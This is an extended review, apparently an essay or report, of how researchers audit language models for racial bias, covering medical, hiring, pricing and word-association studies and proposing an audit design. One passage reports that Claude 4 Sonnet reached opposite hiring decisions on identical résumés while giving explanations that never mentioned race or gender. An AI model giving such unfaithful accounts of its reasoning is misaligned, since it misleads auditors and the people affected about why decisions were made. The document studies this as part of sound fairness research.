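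Five days after the study was published, the Foundation for American Innovation's blog post *Unpacking the Bias in Claims of AI Bias* (2023) called it a "fishing expedition". The post objected that the questions invited bad answers and that the physicians classified disputed claims as debunked.

The objection that the questions were leading is fair for part of the study. "Tell me about skin thickness differences between Black and white skin" assumes that there are differences, and a chatbot that describes some may only be following its wording. But a medical student could easily ask it that way, and GPT-4 rejected a similar assumption about pain thresholds in all five runs, so a leading question did not force a bad answer. The objection does not apply to the kidney question that mentioned neither race nor a difference.

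The objection to the coding is stronger. Omiye and colleagues state that skin thickness does not differ by race, and cite one study from 2000 that measured women's skin with calipers. The post quotes a 2022 meta-analysis in which the epidermis, the outer layer, was thinner in white people than in Black and Asian people everywhere except the back of the forearm. Both findings could be right, because calipers measure more than the outer layer. Still, the claim that there is no difference was too strong, and an answer that accurately described mixed evidence should not count as an error.

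The post quotes a 2020 paper which warned that removing race from the formula for estimating kidney function would lead to underestimates in Black patients. Omiye and colleagues cite later recommendations from American kidney organisations to remove race. Whatever the formula's statistical merits, a chatbot that recommended it in 2023 was giving outdated advice, so "outdated" would have been easier to defend than "debunked".

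The critic's own evidence is weak. The critic tests a single prompt on ChatGPT-4, prints one reply, assumes that the physicians would have marked it as wrong, and dismisses the other questions after "a quick scan". The critic also seems to have read the literature with an expectation. Of the three skin studies quoted in the post as evidence of differences, one found no significant difference in the thickness of the epidermis or upper dermis, and the quotation from another is about the skin's barrier function.

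Neither side's argument depends on careless coding. The third physician had to settle only one of the 180 answers. But agreement between two coders shows only that they applied the same standard, which could still be wrong.

Later studies have had mixed results. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the true and false statements that 222 trainees had rated in the 2016 study. GPT-4 accepted 9 percent of the false statements, compared with 12 percent for the trainees and 24 percent for Gemini Pro. Pain ratings did not differ significantly between Black and white patients. These figures are much easier to interpret than a count of bad answers because they include a human comparison.

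The same paper also treats a wide confidence interval as evidence of no difference. It reports that Black patients were less likely to receive a high pain rating where false beliefs were more common, and that this did not differ between humans and models. One estimate behind that claim compares how false beliefs related to ratings for GPT-4 and for the trainees. Its confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 1,312.63, where 1 means no difference, so it cannot show that GPT-4 and the trainees were alike in this respect.

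Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* reports that three chatbots did not consistently over-represent Black and Hispanic patients across types of cancer, although two of them linked these patients with substance abuse more often than they did white or Asian patients. These studies address different questions from the original, so they neither confirm nor refute its result. Rerunning the nine questions on current models, with an agreed answer key, would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published such a test. *Same child, different risk*, a later study of childhood obesity, still uses the disputed label "debunked" for the 2023 answers.

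### Automated coders with gaps of their own

Large audits produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers often have software score them. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) showed that the choice of software can reverse the result. They had early GPT models continue sentences about women and men, then compared scoring tools. In one GPT-3 test, the classifier Detoxify rated the texts about women 1.83 times as toxic as those about men, while another classifier, Perspective API, rated them 0.85 times as toxic.

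The measured bias also depended on how many outputs the researchers kept. When they kept only the most toxic of GPT-2's 20 continuations, texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans were 1.32 times as toxic as those about European Americans. When they kept the ten most toxic, the ratio fell to 1.05. Detoxify gave a very high toxicity score to a sentence in which a bride was the victim of rape, although the sentence did not insult her. The models are obsolete, but researchers still have to choose a scoring tool, and one that confirms their expectations will look more accurate to them.

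Many researchers now use language models to label texts, and the instructions affect these labels too. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the share of texts that a Mistral model labeled as opposing abortion ranged from 37.1 to 53.9 percent depending on the prompt, while the correct share was 67.5 percent.

A model used to annotate text can also treat racial groups differently. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about 211 short biographies, changing only the name. Most gaps were small, and 116 of 2,964 comparisons were significant after correction. The models labeled people with Black names aggressive 1.2 percentage points more often than people with white names.

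Dialect had a much larger effect. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both standard American English and African American English. The models labelled the African American English versions professional in tone 77 percentage points less often and toxic 9 points more often. Professional tone is partly a matter of style, so human coders might show some of the same gap. The difference in toxicity labels is harder to justify, because the message is the same in both versions.

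These gaps can distort an audit of another model. Suppose a chatbot is equally polite to everyone but adapts to how users write, so it uses African American English in 30 percent of its answers to Black users and none of its answers to white users. If the coder labels text in that dialect toxic 9 percentage points more often, the audit will show the chatbot as 2.7 points more toxic towards Black users. A coder's bias can also hide a real penalty. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, which could offset a chatbot's tendency to describe Black candidates less favourably.

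Törnberg's interpretation is open to question. The paper treats lower ratings for confidence and higher ratings for intelligence as parts of a stereotype of Asian people, and higher ratings for hireability as overcorrection. Each reading is plausible, but if penalties and advantages both confirm the theory, only nearly identical ratings across groups could count against it. The paper also stresses that 18 of the 19 models rated Black names as more aggressive, although only one of those gaps was significant. Since every model judged the same biographies with names from the same list, their agreement is weaker evidence than 18 separate studies would be.

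### The pain-management audit

The November 2026 audit by Young and Matthews is useful here because its main results are null and they disclose how the study developed. They first tested four models on six invented emergencies, such as a broken thigh, and then tested 24 configurations of 17 models on those emergencies and the 50 Q-Pain cases. The two studies produced 58,080 responses for analysis.

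The researchers hypothesised that stating a patient's race would not affect pain ratings or recommendations for strong opioids. They also hypothesised that patients with non-white names would receive lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids than white men, as many do from human doctors. No model in the first study fit the second hypothesis, and the second study's few hints of a difference favoured Black patients.

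Young and Matthews did not preregister either study, and they finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. But according to their project log, they planned the comparison between names and labels before testing the names. A prediction of no difference that was written after finding none adds no evidence. The failed prediction is less suspicious, because someone fitting hypotheses to the data would normally choose ones that succeed. It could still make the null result seem more surprising than it was.

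Other disclosures show how easily an audit can produce a null result. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61 to 100 percent of responses. The pilot could hardly have found a racial difference in pain ratings, so the researchers removed the number. The second study had only six emergencies, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.031. Correcting for seven comparisons raises it to about 0.22, so no result could have been statistically significant. On the Q-Pain cases, nine of the 17 configurations offered white men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so they could hardly have offered one to other patients more often.

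The paper handles these limits well, describing the opioid results as no detected difference and not as proof of none.

The audit also came close to a false positive. When names were the only cue, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names. On average, the model rated the other groups' pain 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that the model took white men's pain less seriously. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so they present the choice of name as a possible explanation.

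The researchers looked at interim results while testing their analysis code. A corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044, although its data had not changed, because adding another model had altered the random numbers used in the calculation. They changed the procedure to prevent this and disclosed the episode. A researcher who wanted a significant result could have reported 0.044 without disclosing the change.

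### Whether null results go unpublished

Even if every published paper reported all its results, there could still be publication bias, because journals might prefer papers that find bias or researchers might not write up audits that find none. A common check is to compare small studies with large ones. If the small studies report bigger effects, other small studies with unremarkable results may have gone unpublished.

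*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) checked 12 results about persuasion for publication bias. One test suggested that small studies differed from large ones, while another found no sign of missing studies. Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of audits for racial bias, so there is no direct evidence on whether publication bias distorts that literature.

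The indirect evidence for publication bias is inconclusive. Young and Matthews cite two reviews, covering 38 and 92 studies, that describe bias as pervasive in medical uses of language models, but reviews of published work omit results that researchers never published. Null results do get published, however, including Young and Matthews's own and those of Vohra and Ravikiran. Psychology gives some reason for concern. Vaccaro recounts a 2015 project in which 97 percent of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36 percent of the repeat studies did. Audits of language models may not have the same problem, because researchers can use much larger samples.

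### What the usual remedies can cure

Preregistration commits researchers to their prompts, models, outcomes and stopping point before they collect data. It prevents them from presenting the best of 20 analyses as the only one, as long as readers compare the paper with the plan. Horton and colleagues doubt the benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary for such experiments, because they make it easy to search for a result.

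But low costs also make preregistration easy to abuse, because a researcher can run the whole experiment privately and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which helps only if they answer honestly. Preregistration also doesn't prevent design mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran preregistered their audit and still put Black names on weaker applications in a follow-up test.

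Reporting every configuration shows whether a gap depends on one prompt or model. Vaccaro suggests registering the full set and a rule for combining the results in advance. But the researcher still chooses the set. Including ten near-copies of a prompt that shows a gap will make the gap look robust, and including ten tasks in which the model approves everyone will make it look negligible.

In blinded coding, the coders do not know which group or model an answer belongs to. This keeps their expectations about the group out of borderline decisions. It works well for names, which researchers can delete, but not for dialect, which is part of the text. Blinding also cannot correct a mistaken standard, so it would not have changed the beliefs about skin thickness held by the physicians in Omiye and colleagues' study.

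Using human coders does not fully solve the problems of automated coding. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. But even with 1,000 human labels, about 20 percent of the overall conclusions were wrong.

Working with sceptics can help researchers choose a standard. Before collecting data, both sides would agree which questions are fair, what counts as a wrong answer and which result would change their minds. Omiye and colleagues could have agreed with their critic to accept a balanced answer about skin and to keep the plain kidney question. A sceptic also has a motive to look for confounds that the other researchers would miss. The arrangement fails if both sides share a false assumption, or if the sceptic insists on a test too small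 to find anything.

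## Evidence that some gaps are discrimination

If a model uses race in its decisions, the gap should keep the same direction across different names, applicants and wordings of the task. It should also change when the auditor removes the model's access to the group signal, for example by deleting the names. A gap that comes from one famous name or one awkward phrase should fail these tests.

Passing these tests does not prove that a gap is discrimination against the group. If nearly every Black name on a list also suggests a lower social class, a penalty for class will also be consistent across names and disappear when the names are removed. Discrimination can also fail the tests, since a model can favour one group for some jobs and another group for others. But a gap that passes is much harder to attribute to something else. One that passes is the shift away from "professor" that Yang and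 colleagues measured when they changed the subjects of biographies to women.

### Fourteen models and one hiring task

Gao and colleagues built their 24,024 pairs of invented candidates from 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs, with four pairs per posting, so their audit can show whether a gap holds across thousands of jobs and profiles. In the table, a positive gap favours Black names.

| Model | Share of yes answers | Pairs with yes only to the white name | Pairs with yes only to the Black name | Gap in points | 95 percent confidence interval |
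|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | −2.12 | −2.43 to −1.82 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | +0.14 | −0.21 to +0.48 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | +0.16 | −0.27 to +0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | +0.16 | −0.07 to +0.40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | +0.35 | −0.02 to +0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | +0.37 | +0.01 to +0.73 |
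| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | +0.40 | +0.07 to +0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | +0.61 | +0.35 to +0.87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | +0.67 | +0.47 to +0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | +0.70 | +0.44 to +0.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | +1.04 | +0.66 to +1.42 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | +1.04 | +0.73 to +1.32 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | +1.60 | +1.29 to +1.91 |
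| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | +3.01 | +2.51 to +3.50 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names. Seven of the thirteen newer models favoured Black names by a margin that remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap in either direction.

McNemar's test, which the researchers used to check these gaps, counts only the discordant pairs, meaning those in which the two applicants got different answers. If names had no systematic effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. GPT-3.5-turbo had 1,396 of them, so about 698 should have favoured each race. With b for the pairs that favoured the Black name and c for the pairs that favoured the white name, the test statistic is

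χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this is

χ² = (|443 − 953| − 1)²/(443 + 953) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 185.6

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The test treats all the pairs as independent, although each posting has four pairs. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the posting as the unit, and the gap remained highly significant.

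Flip rates were a poor guide to these gaps. GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 11.7 percent of pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the changes split almost evenly and its statistic is only 0.5. Gemma 4 31B changed its answer in 2.3 percent of pairs, the lowest rate in the audit, yet its statistic is 46.8.

The paired design rules out several confounds. Both applicants have the same schooling and work history, so the strength of their applications cannot differ. The model sees one candidate at a time, so list order cannot affect its answer. It answers yes or no, so coders don't have to interpret the response. General sensitivity to wording would change many answers, but it should not consistently favour one race across thousands of combinations of names and jobs.

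GPT-3.5-turbo's high pass rate is a possible complication. Heckman and Siegelman's argument implies that a model that responds less sharply to qualifications under Black names will favour white applicants when most applicants pass and Black applicants when most fail. This could explain some of the contrast between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models, which passed fewer applicants, but it does not fit GLM-5.1, which passed 65 percent of applicants and still favoured Black names.

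The names are a bigger problem because they can also signal class, and a penalty for class could produce GPT-3.5-turbo's gap without any reaction to race. Class is a less plausible explanation for the newer models, which would have to favor applicants who seem poorer. But Gao and colleagues do not report results for individual names, and their confidence intervals account for variation in the sample of postings but not in the list of names.

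They also used a single prompt for all fourteen models and turned off reasoning where they could. A reworded prompt or a model that reasons before it answers might give a different result. Vohra and Ravikiran's null results in hiring, lending and triage, for example, came from other models and prompts.

The researchers' main claim, that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, depends on a single model from 2023. They suggest that companies' training methods first pushed models from favouring white names to favouring Black ones, and later towards neutrality. But Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured non-white people in Tamkin and colleagues' audit.

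Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). They report that racial and gender gaps are correlated across models and take this as a sign of a common cause in training. The correlation in the published figures is about 0.3, but it drops to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gender gap but no significant racial gap.

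### Advice to buyers and ratings of teachers

Two older audits varied the task more than Gao and colleagues did. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 for advice about a named person. Some prompts asked how much to offer the person for a bicycle, a car or a house. Others asked for a starting salary or the person's chances of winning an election or a chess match. The researchers ran each combination of 42 prompt templates and 40 names 100 times, for 168,000 responses.

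Each request came in three versions. One gave no details, another added a description, and the last also included a relevant number, such as the item's market value. The average offers were:

| Item | Information in the prompt | Seller with a Black name | Seller with a white name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | None | $74 | $154 |
| Bicycle | Description | $338 | $342 |
| Bicycle | Description and value | $394 | $394 |
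| Car | None | $16,410 | $18,718 |
| Car | Description | $8,175 | $8,199 |
| Car | Description and value | $12,315 | $12,461 |
| House | None | $351,640 | $348,488 |
| House | Description | $275,710 | $302,528 |
| House | Description and value | $449,412 | $449,675 |

With no details about a bicycle, the model recommended offering white sellers about twice as much as Black sellers. The gap disappeared once the prompt included its market value, so the model had apparently filled in missing information with stereotypes. White men account for most of the gap. The average recommended offer was $226 for white men, $86 for Black men, $81 for white women and $61 for Black women.

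Adding information to the prompt did not always reduce gaps between groups, even when that information was a number. Describing the house created a gap of nearly $27,000, and some of the model's replies stated an assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. In a race for city council, the model estimated the chance of winning at 43 percent for both groups until the prompt mentioned that the candidate had raised $300,000. The estimate then rose to 52 percent for white names and only 45 percent for Black ones. The prompt forbade an answer of exactly 50, which may have exaggerated a slight preference by pushing answers to one side or the other.

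Salinas and colleagues report similar results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three other companies' models, so the gaps are unlikely to be specific to GPT-4. The main exception to the direction of the gaps was basketball, where GPT-4 predicted higher rankings for players with Black names, which also fits a stereotype.

They also checked whether a few unusual names had produced the gaps. They averaged the results for each name, leaving out sports, and found that Black names did worse as a group. This is good evidence that the gaps didn't come from a single odd first name, but every Black first name was paired with the surname Washington and every white one with Becker. If the model reacted to the surnames, all twenty Black names would do worse. The first names were also among those that people most reliably identify by race, and such names tend to signal class as well.

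The researchers interpret the gaps as evidence of disparate impact because they varied the name rather than race itself. They do not claim to have shown that the model treated people differently because of race.

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained the files of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, titles and pronouns. They assigned the applicant's college at random from three large Texas universities so that it would not reveal the original applicant's race.

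Eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, rated the applicants from 1 to 5. They generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The differences were at most about 0.2 standard deviations, which the paper calls moderate. The two models from the French company Mistral showed smaller racial gaps than the others.

The pattern persisted in several checks on GPT-3.5. The researchers reworded the instructions by having GPT-4 translate them into another language and back. They removed the interviews, dropped a step in which the model summarised the candidate, and told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to students by race.

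The researchers also asked each model to identify the applicants' race. In most cases, more than 90 percent of the answers matched the intended race, so the models could at least recognise the signal. The gap also kept the same direction across 801 files and twenty names per group. Together, these results make a response to race the most likely explanation, although the names could still have conveyed other things.

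These results are hard to combine into a single description of a model. GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants for teaching jobs and Black students for maths awards, but favoured white applicants in Gao and colleagues' screening task and white sellers in Salinas and colleagues' purchases. The auditors may have used different versions of the model, and they used different names. Still, a gap can be consistent across hundreds of profiles in one task and reverse in another, so no single audit here supports the general conclusion that GPT-3.5 favours white people.

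### Editing a model's representation of race

Auditors can also look for discrimination by changing the model's internal calculations without changing the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* after finding gaps in a hiring test.

The researchers began with simple prompts that asked whether to interview a candidate and told the model not to discriminate. Four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. They then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its website. With details from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

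Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, whether the employer was Meta, General Motors or the software company Palantir. Meta's description included language about diversity, but deleting those passages made little difference.

The size of the gap varied much more. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap in the Meta test disappeared. It came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates.

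Each of these prompts included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over all four. One instruction told the model to question requirements that might exclude protected groups, which could itself encourage a preference for minority candidates. Two others explicitly warned against favouring disadvantaged groups. The paper gives no results for the realistic prompts without one of these instructions, so it cannot show how much of the gap the instructions caused.

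To edit the models, the researchers used their activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each piece of text as it passes through the model's layers. They took invented decision scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and averaged the activations for prompts about white people and for prompts about Black people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ. They then moved every set of activations, v, to the midpoint between the groups, m:

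v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the race direction. If prompts about white people average 4 on this scale and prompts about Black people average 2, the midpoint is 3. The edit moves candidates at 2.2 and 3.9 to 3. It changes nothing unrelated to that direction. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer of the model.

After the edit, the gaps in the four open models were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit changes a specific internal quantity and leaves the name in place, so if the gap disappears, the model was probably using that quantity to decide. Changing the prompt gives a different kind of evidence, because deleting a name removes everything it conveys, along with its spelling and tokens.

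The most informative test signalled race through colleges instead of names. The researchers took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. An edit the researchers had derived from names removed most of this gap too. "Morehouse College" and "Jamal" have little in common as strings of text, so rare spellings can't easily explain why the same edit affects both. The most likely explanation is that the models represent race similarly, whichever signal suggests it.

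The method can still mislead because the direction is the average difference between two sets of prompts. If Black names in those prompts also suggest class or age, the direction will include those too. Pairing colleges of roughly similar academic standing reduces this concern, but the researchers acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region.

An edit can also close a gap by disrupting the model. In the realistic setting, the edit raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Correcting bias cannot explain the whole increase, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Raising every candidate to the level of the most favoured group would add about half the racial gap plus half the gender gap. Since the gaps were at most 12 points, that would add no more than 12 points, less than the 13.5 observed. The same model also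 lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while two of the other models lost less than half a point. A cruder version of the edit, which set the race and gender components to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The case that race causes the gap would be stronger if moving the activations the same distance in an unrelated direction left the gap intact. The paper does not report this placebo test. The researchers also could not edit the commercial models, whose internal calculations are not public, so the cause of those models' gaps is less certain.

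The models' explanations did not help identify the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's name and pronouns, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams for her 20 years of experience and transferable skills but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, for an outdated format and too much government work. An auditor who read only the explanation for Baker would find nothing suspicious.

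### Word associations and decisions

Some researchers look for bias in the words a model associates with a group. They adapt the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. Many people sort faster when negative words share a key with a marginalised group, even if they reject prejudice when asked. Psychologists have long disagreed about what this difference in speed measures.

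Language models don't have comparable reaction times. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instead gave models a list of words and asked them to write "black" or "white" after each. For a list with equal numbers of positive and negative words, the score is

bias = (negative share of the words paired with "black") + (positive share of the words paired with "white") − 1

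Random pairing gives a score of about ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. In a published example, GPT-4 paired all eight negative words with "black" and all eight positive words with "white", which gives the maximum score of 1. Across eight models, the researchers found stereotypical associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

The strongest racial associations involved the word "black", and associations with African names were weaker. This may be because "black" is also a colour. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3 70B. The version that Meta had trained to behave acceptably linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons in 91.4 percent of cases, and in 93.6 percent when the prompt made clear that the words were colours. With names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure fell to 38.5 percent, below the 50 percent expected from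 random pairing.

Sun and colleagues think the model failed to recognise race and so did not apply what it had learned about avoiding prejudice. In a smaller version of the model, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from a phrase clearly about race. Stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Karvonen and Marks reduced a hiring gap by neutralising race, but here making race more prominent inside the model reduced the measured bias, so an auditor cannot assume that hiding race from a model always makes it fairer.

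The result also has a simpler possible explanation. Black is a common colour for revolvers, and many negative English expressions use the word. If the model was interpreting the word as a colour, its answers are weak evidence of how it would treat Black people. The names are a better test, and with names the association reversed.

The more important question for an audit is whether associations predict decisions. Bai and colleagues had models write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then decide which candidate should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial job. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job. But GPT-4 had also written the profiles. If it gave the Black candidate more clerical experience, its recommendation may have followed from that experience, and the bias would be in how it wrote the profiles.

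GPT-4's decisions were more biased when its associations were stronger. The odds of a decision against the marginalised group were about 2.7 times as high at an association score of 1 as at a score of 0. Starting from even odds, that would raise the probability from 50 to 73 percent. However, the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, and a model that has just paired "black" with a list of unpleasant words may continue the pattern in its next answer. The decisions also closely resembled the word lists, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no.

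Other evidence is mixed. Bai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's internal associations did not predict bias in its applications. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes an experiment in which associations with neutral words correlated above 0.85 with the tone of the text that models then wrote, though tone is much closer to word association than a hiring decision is. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which adapts the test to measure selfishness in 24 models, says the scores should be interpreted as associations between words, not as unconscious attitudes.

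Audits of real teaching applications give a reason to doubt that word associations predict hiring ratings. Gaebler and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that they generally rated Black applicants slightly higher than white ones. In Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had extreme negative associations with "black", and Claude 3 Sonnet was one of the two models with the most biased decisions. Someone who predicted the hiring ratings from the word associations would probably have got the direction wrong. Bai and colleagues recommend using associations as a first sign of where to look, which seems right, but the decisions themselves still need to be audited.

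### Stated race and indirect signals

A model can use race when the prompt states it or when something else in the prompt, such as a name, suggests it. Companies have mostly trained models to handle prompts that state race. Salinas and colleagues found that GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt specified someone's race, yet it gave quite different prices to people with different names. When Sun and colleagues asked the trained version of Llama 3 70B whether it agreed with racial stereotypes, it agreed 8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the version without that training. An audit that only states race could miss bias that depends on indirect signals.

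Stating race sometimes has a larger effect than implying it with names, as it did in Tamkin and colleagues' audit. Auditors therefore need to test both, and should not assume that results from names show the model's real bias and that stating race hides it.

A model may infer race from an indirect signal, such as a college, and respond to that inference, which is how Karvonen and Marks interpret their results. It may also respond to the signal without inferring race, which may explain the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured. Both can harm the same people, but the model uses race only in the first case, and auditors who see only outputs often can't tell which occurred.

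The distinction also affects what a company can do about a gap. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real teaching applications, but the models could still infer applicants' race accurately, and the groups' pass rates barely changed. This is consistent with their finding that names affect ratings, because the effect of a name was small and real applicants also differ in experience and in how they answer interview questions. Deleting names may therefore leave most of the difference between groups in place.

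### Gaps that favour minorities

Most of the significant racial gaps in recent hiring audits favour Black applicants. The test for discrimination is the same whichever group is favoured, even though hiring in the United States has historically favoured white applicants. If an applicant called Greg would have got an interview under the name Jamal, and the model's use of race made the difference, then Greg lost the interview because of race. McNemar's statistic is also the same if the counts of pairs favouring each group are swapped. Gao and colleagues conclude that a preference for either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

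A small advantage for Black applicants is still a preference, even if it makes up for disadvantages they face elsewhere. An employer or a legislature might accept that justification. But Salinas and colleagues, who found gaps against Black people, argue that even a justifiable disparity should result from a deliberate decision that weighs its benefits and drawbacks. An employer who installs Llama 3.1 8B has made no such decision and probably doesn't know about the preference.

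It would also be a haphazard way to compensate anyone. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by three points on average, but in 1,460 pairs it accepted the applicant with the white name and rejected an otherwise identical applicant with the Black name.

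## Audit designs that separate the causes

The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues rules out list order and coding errors as causes of its gaps, but not class. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* covers three response formats but signals race only through names. An auditor who wants to separate all the main causes has to plan the checks together, because they usually can't be added after the data are collected.

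Suppose an employer uses a language model to score job applications from 0 to 100. In a quick test, an auditor puts two copies of an application in one prompt, the first under a white name and the second under a Black name, and asks for a score for each. Across a few dozen applications, with five names per group, the copies with Black names average three points lower. The gap could come from race, the class the names suggest, the order of the copies, or several other causes.

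### What to estimate, and how small is small enough

The auditor first writes down the effect to estimate. Here it is the average change in score when an application signals a Black applicant instead of a white one, with the suggested social class held equal, across the kinds of applications this employer receives. A second estimate lets class vary as it does among distinctively Black and white names, because applicants with those names face the combined effect of race and class.

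The auditor also fixes a margin, the largest gap that would count as negligible. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 and the employer interviews the top half, a one-point drop in a group's scores lowers its pass rate by about 3.3 percentage points, so a margin of half a point allows a loss of about 1.7 percentage points. That is not much less than the 2.1-percentage-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers, so a regulator might want a smaller margin. Halving the margin would require roughly four times as much data.

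In *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) recommend starting from a narrow question of this kind. They sort bias tests into three levels: word associations, decisions in an artificial task, and output that imitates real use. A test should match the question in level and subject. In one psychology experiment they cite, people's associations with Afrocentric hair predicted their reactions to a case of hair discrimination at work better than their general attitudes to Black people did. For this employer, the closest match is its own scoring prompt, applied to applications like the ones it receives.

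Morehouse and colleagues also propose "no-lose" experiments, which are worth publishing whether or not they find an effect. An audit that compares rival causes is one example, and it gives the auditor less reason to keep searching until a gap appears.

### Building the prompts

The auditor chooses 80 names, 20 for each combination of race (Black or white) and suggested class (higher or lower). People rate the names beforehand so that the Black and white lists match on class. The auditor then puts every name on each of 200 applications, making 16,000 prompts with one application each. Comparing Black and white names within a class measures the racial gap, and comparing higher-class and lower-class names within a race measures the effect of class.

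Names that suggest high status may also be rare. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* separates the two by comparing ten elite, ten common and ten rare Chilean surnames. When forced to guess people's schooling, all eight models linked the elite surnames with high status more strongly than they did the rare ones, so rarity alone could not explain the association. An auditor can also control for rarity by including both common and rare names in each list.

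An audit should compare one name with another rather than with a blank. In the Chilean experiment, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower with a surname than without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. An auditor who compared Black names with a blank line could mistake the effect of adding any name for a racial penalty.

The second cue is membership in a professional society, such as one for Black engineers or a general one of similar standing. These applications show initials instead of a first name, so the two cues stay separate. The auditor uses 20 societies per group because a single society could have a reputation of its own.

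The auditor asks the model, in separate conversations, which race each version suggests. Keita and colleagues found that four models recognised their Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions at least 98.5 percent of the time but identified the white versions as white only 8 percent of the time, mostly saying that they could not tell. An auditor who measures the gap between such Black and white versions is therefore comparing Black applicants with applicants of no particular race.

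A placebo contrast for names needs no extra prompts. The auditor randomly splits the 40 white names into two sets of 20, balanced by class, calculates the gap between the sets, and repeats this a thousand times. If many of these random gaps are at least as large as the real gap, the choice of names could explain the real one. For the society line, the auditor rewords another line by a similar amount, following the paraphrase baseline of Yang and colleagues, and records the average change in score with its sign.

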